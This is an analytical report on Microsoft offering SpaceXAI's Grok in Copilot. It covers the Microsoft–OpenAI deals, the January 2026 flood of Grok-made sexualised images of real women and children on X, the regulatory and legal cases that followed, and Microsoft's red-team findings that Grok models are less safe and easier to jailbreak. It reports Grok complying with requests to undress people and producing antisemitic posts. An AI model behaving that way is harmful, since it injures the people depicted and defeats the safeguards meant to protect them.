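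Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began in 2019. Microsoft has committed $13 billion and had paid $11.9 billion of it by mid-2026, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI* ("Microsoft reveals for the first time how much it earned from working with OpenAI").

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025, as OpenAI restructured its for-profit business. Microsoft came out with about 27% of OpenAI, according to Game Industry Library's summary of a later filing. That figure is "as-converted", meaning it treats holdings that can become ordinary shares as if they already had. The deal valued the stake at $135 billion, which implies that OpenAI as a whole was worth $500 billion.

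OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now ran through 2032, according to VectorShift. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it offer OpenAI computing power before a competitor could. *Microsoft Secures 20% of OpenAI Revenue Through 2032* reported that change, but the date in its headline conflicts with Microsoft's later announcement that the revenue share ends in 2030.

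OpenAI was already working with Microsoft's competitors. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, listed a deal to use Google's cloud and a larger one with Amazon in February 2026. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and became the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for AI agents unrelated to Microsoft's Frontier program. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but did not sue.

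On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement that let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. Much of the earlier contract had depended on whether OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Quartz (2026) described as AI that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. Under the amendment, the revenue share no longer depends on AGI.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
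|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | About 27% | No change announced |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Where OpenAI may sell its models | To developers only through Azure, until AGI | Any cloud, though products normally reach Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue, subject to the AGI condition | 20% of revenue through 2030, up to a cap |
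| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue from OpenAI products it resells | No revenue share |
| OpenAI's commitment to Azure | Another $250 billion | Still in force |

The 20% rate after April comes from an unnamed source who spoke to CNBC, and the companies have not published the size of the cap. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) presented the amendment as a trade in which Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and no longer had to share its revenue from reselling them.

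Under this contract, OpenAI cannot simply withdraw GPT from Copilot next year, so Microsoft did not need Grok to guard against that. But the licence does not guarantee that OpenAI's future models will be the best available. The licence is also no longer exclusive, so Amazon or Google can offer those models to their customers, and Microsoft has to distinguish Copilot in other ways. One way is to offer a wide choice of models, although SpaceXAI also sells Grok elsewhere.

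### OpenAI as a customer and an investment

Microsoft's income from OpenAI grew quickly in the quarter when Microsoft launched the Grok preview. From July to September 2026, the company received $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its revenue. Bishop (2026) notes in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices together.

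In the previous financial year, the total was $24.1 billion, an average of about $6 billion a quarter. The latest quarter was about two-thirds above that average. Both figures include revenue-share payments as well as cloud services. Microsoft does not publish its profit on this business, an omission Prior (2026) complained about in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. That profit depends heavily on the split between the two, because the cloud services require expensive data centres while the revenue share costs Microsoft little to earn.

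OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion three months earlier, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). The amount a customer owes normally rises with sales, so the increase alone does not suggest that OpenAI has trouble paying. But Microsoft would be a major creditor if OpenAI ran short of cash.

Microsoft also counts on OpenAI for future sales. In January 2026, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's commercial backlog, which is contracted business not yet recorded as revenue. Asked about this on an earnings call, Microsoft's management said that the other 55% came from many industries and regions and had grown 28% in a year, according to StatementDog's transcript, *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. The total backlog was $677 billion in September, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release. If OpenAI's share was still 45%, it accounted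 for about $305 billion of that.

Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, estimates the share of Microsoft's AI revenue that depends on OpenAI, based on an analysis of Microsoft's filings. The estimate doesn't measure how much of Copilot's work OpenAI's models do, and Microsoft could replace GPT in every Office application without changing the revenue share much.

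Nadella had already talked about this kind of risk in October 2025, when he told analysts that if all cloud demand came from "just one meter" (one type of metered service), it was "really not a long-term business we want to be in". CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* also quoted him as saying that whenever Microsoft turned down some business, he felt better the next day. He was talking about cloud customers and what they buy, which Microsoft cannot diversify by adding models to Word.

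Microsoft's stake in OpenAI affects its reported profits much less than the stake's $135 billion value in the October 2025 deal suggests. Microsoft uses the equity method, so it records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses instead of the market value of its holding. In June 2026, Microsoft's books listed all of its equity-method investments at a combined $12 billion, less than a tenth of that value.

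Microsoft's investments in OpenAI can still raise or lower its profits. In the financial year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion from them, about 4% of its pre-tax income, compared with a loss of $4.8 billion the year before. Most of the gain came from OpenAI's restructuring. In the latest quarter, the net gain was only $207 million.

Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and recorded a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in the quarter to June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Copilot customers who switch from GPT to Claude therefore move work between two companies that Microsoft partly owns. Microsoft has no recorded investment of this kind in SpaceXAI.

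### How Claude spread through Copilot

Microsoft began to diversify Copilot's models a year before it added Grok. On 24 September 2025, it offered Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the Researcher agent and in Copilot Studio. Microsoft said in the announcement that Copilot would "continue to be powered by OpenAI's latest models". Customers building agents in Copilot Studio could use Claude and OpenAI models side by side (Microsoft, 2025).

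By the time Grok 4 reached developers on Azure, Claude was also in the Office Agent, which creates documents and presentations from a chat. CentrumXP's *Sztuczna inteligencja Elona Muska Grok 4 dostępny w Azure AI Foundry* treated both as part of a trend of Microsoft adding more and more models from outside OpenAI to its platforms.

Claude's role then grew in ways that Grok's has not. By July 2026, Microsoft had turned Claude on for most commercial customers, offered it for editing in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, built Copilot Cowork with Anthropic's technology, and briefly made Claude the default in several Office applications.

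By early December, the suppliers had very different roles.

| Models | Role in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Usual setting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Used since Copilot's launch; preferred model in Office since July 2026 | On |
| Anthropic's Claude | Researcher, Copilot Studio, chat, Office editing and Cowork | On for most customers outside Europe |
| Microsoft's MAI models | Images in PowerPoint; transcription planned | Part of the product |
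| SpaceXAI's Grok | Preview in Word, Excel and PowerPoint; separate offer in Copilot Studio | Off |

Microsoft has also come to depend on Anthropic. If Anthropic withdrew its models, Microsoft would have to rebuild Cowork with another company's technology or stop offering it. Microsoft depends less on SpaceXAI, because people in the preview would choose another model from the menu if Grok were withdrawn.

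### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft's own models, which it calls MAI (short for Microsoft AI), could reduce its dependence on every outside supplier. In the October 2025 remarks quoted by CRN Asia, Nadella said Microsoft had to pay for its own research and models because they would set it apart in the long run.

So far, the clearest uses of Microsoft's own models in Office are specialised. On its April 2026 earnings call, the company said its models generated images in Bing and PowerPoint, and that it was working towards using one called Transcribe-1 to transcribe speech in Copilot and Teams. Early results showed a 67% increase in how efficiently Transcribe-1 used graphics chips, which would let it do the same work with about 40% fewer chips. For Image-2, the increase was up to 260%, which would cut the number of chips by as much as 72%.

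These savings are in image and speech work, so they do not show that Microsoft can replace GPT for drafting a contract in Word or analysing a workbook in Excel. There is no clear record that any of Microsoft's own models, including the seven it announced in November, has replaced GPT or Claude for the main writing and editing work in Office.

Microsoft also makes its own AI chip, Maia 200. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft said the chip ran both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own, and performed 30% better per dollar than the newest other hardware in its data centres. It also announced a partnership to offer models from the French company Mistral in Microsoft Sovereign Cloud, which is for customers who need tight control over where and how their systems run. That gives Microsoft another supplier in Europe, where it does not yet offer Grok in Office, but the partnership does not cover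 Copilot.

Work sent to another company's model may still involve OpenAI's technology. On the April call, Microsoft said it was building on OpenAI's intellectual property to reduce its costs. One example was Copilot's multi-step search of a customer's files and messages through Work IQ. If Copilot uses the same search to prepare a request for Grok, an analyst who picks Grok still relies partly on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft has not explained whether the search works the same way for every model.

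### Why does Microsoft want several suppliers?

Microsoft's official reason for adding other companies' models is customer choice. In 2025, it presented Claude as part of its commitment to bring the best AI from across the industry to Copilot. The News International reported a similar explanation for Grok. For Copilot Studio, Microsoft said customers should be able to evaluate models and use the one that best suited their business.

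According to Directions on Microsoft (2025), some reports attributed Claude's addition to Microsoft's own tests, in which Claude had done better than GPT, and others to Microsoft's wish to avoid depending too much on OpenAI. Both explanations could be true, because Microsoft can only reduce its dependence if another model is good enough to take over some of the work. Claude met that condition when Microsoft made it the default in Office applications.

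If GPT became unsuitable, Claude would be a more obvious replacement than Grok. Grok's test results in August gave Microsoft good reason to try it, but newer Claude models have since moved well ahead of it at office work.

A third supplier may still strengthen Microsoft's position in negotiations. Microsoft has shown that it can switch its preferred supplier within two months, so an expensive or slow supplier could lose a lot of work. The benefit against OpenAI is modest because the main terms are fixed for years. It would be greater in talks about what happens after 2032, or about the price of running Copilot requests on OpenAI's own servers, now that OpenAI is a subprocessor.

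Grok could be more useful in negotiations with Anthropic. Microsoft has not announced a long-term licence to Claude like the one it has for OpenAI's models, and Anthropic knows how well Claude does at office work. A cheaper model that did this work about as well would limit what Anthropic could charge, though Grok is not yet that good.

**Cover against outages.** A third supplier adds much less protection than a second. Suppose, as an invented example, that each supplier's models are unavailable 0.5% of the time and that their failures are unrelated:

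- With GPT alone, Copilot would have no working model for about 44 hours a year.
- With GPT and Claude, both would be down for about 13 minutes a year.
- With Grok as well, all three would be down for about 4 seconds.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from adding Claude. In practice, several services can fail from the same cause, and users leaving a failed service can overload another. A backup model also helps only if Copilot switches to it automatically, which it is not known to do with Grok, or if users notice the problem and change the model themselves. European customers who have left Claude off would benefit most from another supplier, but Microsoft excludes them from the Grok preview.

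Grok may save Microsoft less money than its list price suggests. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology and can run GPT on its own chips, so its main cost for each GPT request may be hardware and electricity. It probably has to pay SpaceXAI for Grok, especially if the model runs on SpaceXAI's servers. Microsoft also said in July that its systems could handle four times as much Copilot work as at the start of the year. Neither Microsoft nor its suppliers publish the cost of a Copilot request, so it is unclear whether Grok is cheaper for Microsoft than GPT.

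### How much of Copilot's work does each model do?

There are no public figures on each model's share of Copilot use. Microsoft does report growth in some kinds of use. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers using credits, which pay for certain services by the amount used, grew by more than 75% in a quarter. That figure does not separate GPT, Claude and Grok.

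Microsoft 365 Copilot had 30 million seats, or individual user licences, in July 2026, according to Open Magazine's *Microsoft Profit Jumps 31% to $35.8 Billion as AI, Cloud Drive Growth* (2026). Grok is available only to those users who meet the preview's conditions.

Grok's share of Copilot requests could be small. If a tenth of those seats had access to Grok, 3 million people could use it, which is probably a high estimate for a preview that is off by default. If they used Copilot as much as everyone else and sent a tenth of their requests to Grok, it would handle 1% of all requests. Microsoft would still rely on GPT and Claude for nearly all of the rest.

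That share could grow quickly if Microsoft turned Grok on by default or included it in automatic selection. Microsoft would reduce its dependence on OpenAI more by making Grok the preferred model for a common task, such as building spreadsheets, than by only offering it in the menu.

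## What did Grok's image tools do, and how have authorities responded?

From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to undress or sexualise people in ordinary photographs, and it complied on an enormous scale. Most of the people pictured were women, and some were children. Musk's company, then called xAI, restricted the tools in January 2026, but several governments had already begun investigating. The British and EU cases are still undecided, and Virginia and Oregon sued in November.

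### How the images spread

Grok has a public account on X that users can ask to answer questions or alter pictures. In August 2025, xAI gave Grok a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content, according to TechSpot. On 29 December, X added a feature for altering real photographs, according to *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, a story from The Independent republished by Newswav. Grok posted the altered pictures where anyone on X could see them, including the person in the photograph.

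Demand for Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok between that day and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. Both totals include harmless pictures as well as sexual ones.

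Some of the women were influencers, musicians or actresses, while others appeared to be everyday users. One woman wrote on 5 January that she had not given permission and wanted the picture of her deleted at once. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that users also had Grok alter pictures of a Holocaust survivor and of a woman killed by a US immigration agent.

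Tools for making such pictures already existed, but experts on online harassment told the Times that the public posting and the volume were new. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok posted far more images than that within days, though the comparison is rough because many of them showed people in swimwear or underwear.

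The company may have had very few people working to prevent this. Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, according to a Washington Post report based on internal documents and cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million late that year.

### How many images were there?

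The two main estimates of the total come from the Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) gives shares but no total. The researcher Genevieve Oh estimated an hourly rate, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cites the same figure.

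| Estimate | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Not given | About 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, chosen at random | 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised images of men, women or children |

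The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They applied the resulting share to Grok's full output, which they got from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. The images they examined were from 1 to 7 January, so the estimate assumes that the first and last days of the period were similar.

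CCDH's AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It estimated the total by assuming that the other images were like those in the sample:

12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

With a random sample this large, chance could move the result by only about 30,000 images either way. The main uncertainty is what counts as "sexualised", since a stricter definition would give a lower number. CCDH counted images of people in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

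The Times's estimate of 1.8 million is lower than CCDH's 3 million mostly because the Times counted only images of women. The Independent reported that CCDH's total included almost 2 million photorealistic images of women. CCDH also covered two more days, and the Times described its own estimate as conservative.

AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, which suggests that about 43% of all the images showed women dressed that way. The Times found a similar share, at least 41%. The two groups used different methods and covered largely different days, so their agreement makes both results more credible.

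Oh's figure is harder to reconcile with the Times data. TechSpot reported that Oh considered 85% of Grok's images sexualised. At 6,700 sexualised images an hour, that implies about 190,000 images of all kinds a day, while the Times data average about 490,000. Oh may have measured a quieter day or collected only some of the posts.

The estimate for children is much less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to a little over 23,000 on X. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Each image in the sample represents about 230 on X, so misjudging age in ten of them would change the total by about 2,300.

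Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. The evidence doesn't support "at least", because 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum. Some pictures that met CCDH's definition might also fall outside the legal one. Separately, Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British group that works to remove child sexual abuse material, had found sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 made with Grok's own app.

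None of these studies shows how many images were nonconsensual. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves, and some of the people shown may not have existed. The totals also leave out images that users made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

CCDH is a campaigning group that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The group's campaigning and its dispute with Musk are reasons to look closely at its methods, but the Times independently reached a similar figure for women.

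### How the company responded

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes an early post from the Grok account that acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. The post is weak evidence of a company decision, because a chatbot can generate such a post without any information about its maker's actions.

In its first statement, X put the responsibility on users. A spokesperson said the company removed illegal content, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the police. The spokesperson said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 6 January, X's head of product announced record engagement on the platform but did not mention the images.

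X first restricted the feature on 8 January, limiting image creation on Grok's account to paying users. (The Independent gives the date as 9 January.) Conger and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of images. Paying users could still make them.

*Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes further measures that X announced on 14 January. Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for paying or non-paying users anywhere. In places where such images are illegal, Grok would also refuse to generate pictures of real people in bikinis or similar clothing. X promised to remove posts containing nonconsensual nudity or child sexual abuse material.

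The new rules only partly worked. A week later, the Times found that Grok's account ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The rules also did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January.

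Much of the later evidence comes from those suing the company. Virginia alleges that users openly traded ways around Grok's limits and that Musk's companies were slow to stop them. In November, the company, by then called SpaceXSI, replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It said it tests its protections and adjusts them as abusers change tactics. There appear to be no later counts comparable to January's, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.

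### The British cases

On 12 January, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, began investigating whether X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides X, had broken the Online Safety Act. The act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take measures to prevent it and remove it quickly. Ofcom called the restrictions X introduced two days later a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

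Ofcom's investigation covers X but not xAI, the company that made Grok. On 3 February, Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, provides search or produces pornographic material, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom can therefore examine a picture that Grok posted on X, but may be unable to act if someone made the same picture privately in Grok's app.

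Ofcom tested X and Grok in February and March, using its own accounts and devices. In October, it narrowed the case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that users who had not proved they were adults had been able to see some pornography behind X's age checks, but only under specific conditions. The problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed it, and Ofcom set aside the duties that specifically protect children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had met them. Ofcom is still examining whether X protected people from illegal content, including intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

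As of its October update, Ofcom had made no finding against X on those duties. If it believes X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let the company respond. Ofcom can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order advertisers or payment companies to withdraw from X, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom planned another update before the end of 2026.

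The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, is conducting a separate investigation. Ofcom (2026) warned all platforms on 9 September that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

Jess Asato, a Labour MP who had campaigned for a ban on "nudification" apps, is suing xAI. According to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026), she filed her claim at the High Court on 3 June. She alleges misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. The claim does not rely on the Online Safety Act, so the limit on Ofcom's jurisdiction should not affect it.

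Asato says that after she publicly criticised Grok, users made sexualised pictures of her and a video that implied a sexual assault. She says X repeatedly rejected complaints about the material and removed it only after a lawyer intervened. Her lawyers also allege that Grok sometimes added sexual details that users had not requested. Proof of this would weaken the argument that only users were to blame.

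In July, Asato asked the court to make xAI delete every copy of the images, permanently prevent Grok from generating more, and stop using her data for training. She also wants damages. Reuters reported that month that xAI had not filed a defence or immediately responded to questions. As of late October, the court had not granted the order.

### The EU, Ireland and other countries

The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle referred to the outcome as still to come. The Commission faces heavy pressure from the US government to enforce the law less strictly.

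The case may depend partly on whether Grok counts as part of X. X has not mentioned Grok as a risk in any of the three annual risk reports it has published under the DSA. It also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle, an independent researcher, studied the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission may interpret the law differently.

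Ireland's Data Protection Commission has its own investigation, because X's European company is based in Dublin. The commission enforces the GDPR, so its case concerns the use of people's personal data. There is no record of a decision.

Vergnolle cites a Le Monde report from March 2026 that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. X reported record engagement that week, but that does not show that Musk intended it.

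Outside Europe, Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. India, Australia and Brazil also opened investigations.

An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, almost a year after the images appeared. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer when the Commission has yet to enforce the existing ones in this case.

### The American cases

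California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and ordered xAI on the 16th to stop the creation and distribution of nonconsensual sexual imagery, according to *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General, 2026). A week later, 35 attorneys general from both parties wrote to the company, demanding that it delete the existing images, act against the users responsible and let everyone on X decide whether Grok could edit their pictures. The last demand appears in *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* (D.C. Attorney General).

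Private lawsuits began at the same time. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reported a class action filed in California on 23 January. The plaintiffs allege that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from it. Vergnolle also mentions an allegation, reported in September, that the company trained Grok on child sexual abuse material.

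Baltimore sued X, two xAI companies and SpaceX in March under its own consumer protection law. The city is asking for civil penalties and a court order to stop the alleged violations (City of Baltimore, *Complaint*, 2026).

Virginia and Oregon filed separate but similar lawsuits against Elon Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. Virginia had warned the companies in October that it might sue, according to Free Press Journal's *Virginia & Oregon Sue Elon Musk's Companies* (2026). Both states are suing under consumer protection law, so proving that Grok produced harmful images would not be enough. Virginia's central claim is that the companies misled the public about their safeguards.

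Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, sets out Virginia's main allegations:

- xAI left out safeguards that most major AI developers use, in order to push Grok to tens of millions of new users.
- Grok's published system prompts told it to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean someone was underage.
- Limiting the tool to paying users in January did not stop the abuse but made it profitable.
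- X made false or misleading statements that month about its new restrictions, while Grok's app and website could still produce the images.

The January evidence supports part of this. The number of images fell sharply when X restricted the tool, so the company's choices affected how much abuse took place. The claim of deception is harder to judge. X's promise about revealing clothing referred to Grok's account on X, and the company could argue that it never promised the same for the app. But X also said it had "zero tolerance" for nonconsensual nudity while its sister company still offered a tool that could produce it.

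Both states rely heavily on investigations by news organisations. They may need internal documents to prove what the companies knew.

SpaceXSI called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that neither it nor nonconsensual explicit images of real people had any place on X or in Grok. It blamed the people who make such material and said they should be prosecuted. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), the company has filed at least three federal lawsuits against users. The company and the states could both be partly right, because a user can be guilty of a crime and the maker of the tool can still have misled its customers.

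Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, the profits from the alleged violations and an order to prevent more of them. Oregon's requests are similar. The possible penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. Ten thousand violations would mean a $25 million penalty. The Virginia Attorney General (2026) describes the case as seeking justice for "millions of Virginians" with accounts on X. One violation for each of a million accounts would bring the total to $2.5 billion.

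## Is Microsoft right to offer Grok despite the image scandal?

Microsoft has a good case that Grok in Office will not spread images like those that appeared on X, because the Grok models it has described produce only text. It has a weaker answer to the objection that it is rewarding a company with poor safeguards, an objection that would hold even if nobody misused Grok in Copilot. Microsoft also found in its own tests that several versions of Grok were less safe than other models it sells.

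### Who has criticised Microsoft?

Few people, if any, appear to have publicly criticised Microsoft by name for adding Grok to Office. There is no well-known objection from a campaigner, politician, employee, investor or customer. The news agency story in El Día mentioned the scandal as context, and Buckley's warnings on buckleyPLANET were advice to IT departments.

Opponents of Grok's images have mostly targeted Musk's companies or distributors other than Microsoft. British MP Jess Asato is suing xAI. In January 2026, US senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján urged Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores immediately (Fortune, 2026). By then, Microsoft had been selling Grok to software developers for almost eight months.

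The lack of protest does not mean that customers approve, because the preview reaches few people and an employer who dislikes Grok can leave it off. Microsoft also excluded the EU and the UK, where some of the main investigations are under way.

Microsoft's earlier deals with Musk's company drew more direct criticism. After the Build conference in May 2025, the Gizmodo opinion piece *Microsoft’s Partnership With Elon Musk’s Grok AI Isn’t a Feature* called the partnership a "liability" because of Grok's answers about the Holocaust and "white genocide".

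Three months later, Eric Bailey, a senior designer at Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, complained on Mastodon about the release of Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers. He wrote that GitHub had forced it through although an engineering team opposed it, and that the security review had been cursory. Techzine reported that he also considered the decision contrary to the company's values and urged users to complain. GitHub replied that the model had gone through a full review under Microsoft's Responsible AI standards, including automated evaluations and manual testing.

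Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Bailey was criticising his own employer under his own name, which gives his complaint some weight, but a designer may not have seen the whole review. GitHub does not appear to have published the review's results. It did limit the release, much as Microsoft later did in Office. GitHub's *Grok Code Fast 1 is rolling out in public preview* (2025) describes an opt-in preview that companies' administrators had to enable.

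GitHub scheduled the model's retirement for 15 May 2026. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Grok Code Fast 1* (2026) attributes the early date to xAI's withdrawal of the model, not to safety concerns. Bailey's complaint is therefore little evidence about current versions of Grok, but it is still fair to ask how long Microsoft takes to review them. GitHub began offering Grok 4.7 to programmers on 21 September, the day SpaceXAI released it (GitHub, 2026). Microsoft may have tested the model before then, since developers often give partners early access.

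### Could Copilot produce the same images?

SpaceXAI has a separate tool for making pictures and videos, Grok Imagine. Microsoft added Grok's language models to Office, not this tool.

Microsoft's catalogue for software developers lists two recent versions of those models, *grok-4.3* and *grok-4-20-reasoning*, as accepting text and images but producing only text. Such a model can describe a photograph but cannot return an altered copy. This is strong but indirect evidence that Grok in Office cannot alter photographs, because Microsoft has not said which version it uses there.

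Copilot can still make pictures with other models, such as Microsoft's own in PowerPoint. In its technical documentation, Microsoft names FLUX, an image model from the German company Black Forest Labs, as an example of the outside models it hosts for its online services. Microsoft does not appear to have explained what happens when someone who has chosen Grok asks for a picture. Copilot probably sends the request to one of the image models it already uses.

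Choosing Grok in Copilot might weaken one safeguard against sexualized images, but it would not give an employee the tool that X users had. Suppose an employee puts a team photograph into PowerPoint, selects Grok and asks Copilot to show a colleague in her underwear. A filter might block the request before it reaches Grok, or Grok might refuse it. If neither happened, Copilot would still need an image model to make the edit, and that model's own safeguards could stop it. An outsider who doesn't know Microsoft's filters cannot tell how well the other safeguards would work.

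Microsoft gets requests like this without Grok. On 28 September 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported on internal documents from contractors who help improve Copilot's image editing. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors* (2026), some users had asked Copilot to shorten a woman's skirt or enlarge her breasts, and one person who worked on the prompts called many of them "dubiously consensual". Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot prompt reviewers report being flooded with explicit images*, adds that contractors had to evaluate upskirt photographs.

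The contractors compare two edits made by Copilot and choose the better one. According to Bot Mutiny, they consider whether each edit follows the instructions, leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, has visible flaws and looks good overall. None of those criteria concerns consent, though Microsoft may check for it at another stage. It is also unclear from the summary whether Copilot carried out the sexual requests. The contractors seem to have been reviewing the consumer chatbot, not Microsoft 365 Copilot.

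An employer worried about sexual images should therefore ask about the image tool first, whichever language model its staff choose. It should also check its rules on add-ins, because SpaceXAI's Grok add-in for PowerPoint can generate images. The Grok option in Copilot's menu is a much less likely source of sexual images. That would change if Microsoft added Grok Imagine to Copilot, but there is no sign that it plans to.

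### How safe is Grok's text?

Grok's written answers are a more realistic concern in Office. In May 2025, the chatbot gave answers about a supposed "white genocide", which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In antisemitic posts that July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and produced Holocaust denial, according to Euronews (2026). xAI blamed those posts on a faulty code update and later apologised at length.

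Microsoft's tests suggest that those explanations are incomplete and that the model itself was part of the problem. Copilot users may therefore still be at risk, even though Microsoft writes its own system prompt.

Microsoft was preparing to launch Grok 4 on Azure when the July posts appeared. Its staff spent the rest of the month "red teaming" the model, or attacking it to find weaknesses. One source told Tom Warren of The Verge that some of the early reports were "very ugly" (*Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*). Microsoft limited the model to a private preview and would not comment on the record.

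When Microsoft later released Grok 4 more widely, it said it had worked closely with xAI for a month on responsible design and had tested the model's safety. It turned on a content filter by default, but warned in its catalogue that Grok 4 was "less aligned" than other models it had evaluated and offered in the same way. It has given similar warnings about later versions, including Grok 4.1 Fast, to which it added a safety prompt that customers cannot disable.

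| Model | What Microsoft found | Safeguards on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Higher risk of harmful content; lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests | Content filter on by default |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Possible increased risk of explicit or harmful content | Safety prompt that customers cannot disable; content filter advised |
| Grok 4.20 | "Less safe" than comparable models | Customers must use safety instructions and a content filter |
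| Grok 4.3 | "Less safe" than comparable models | Customers must use safety instructions and a content filter |

Microsoft reported "significantly higher" success rates for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, on Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 than on other models. It also found a higher risk of hateful, sexual or violent content and of text that glorifies self-harm. Microsoft described both versions in almost the same words, so its written findings show no improvement from Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.3.

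These warnings deserve more weight than the scandals on X because Microsoft was testing the models for business customers and had a commercial reason to describe them favourably. The warnings also do not depend on how xAI had set up its own chatbot.

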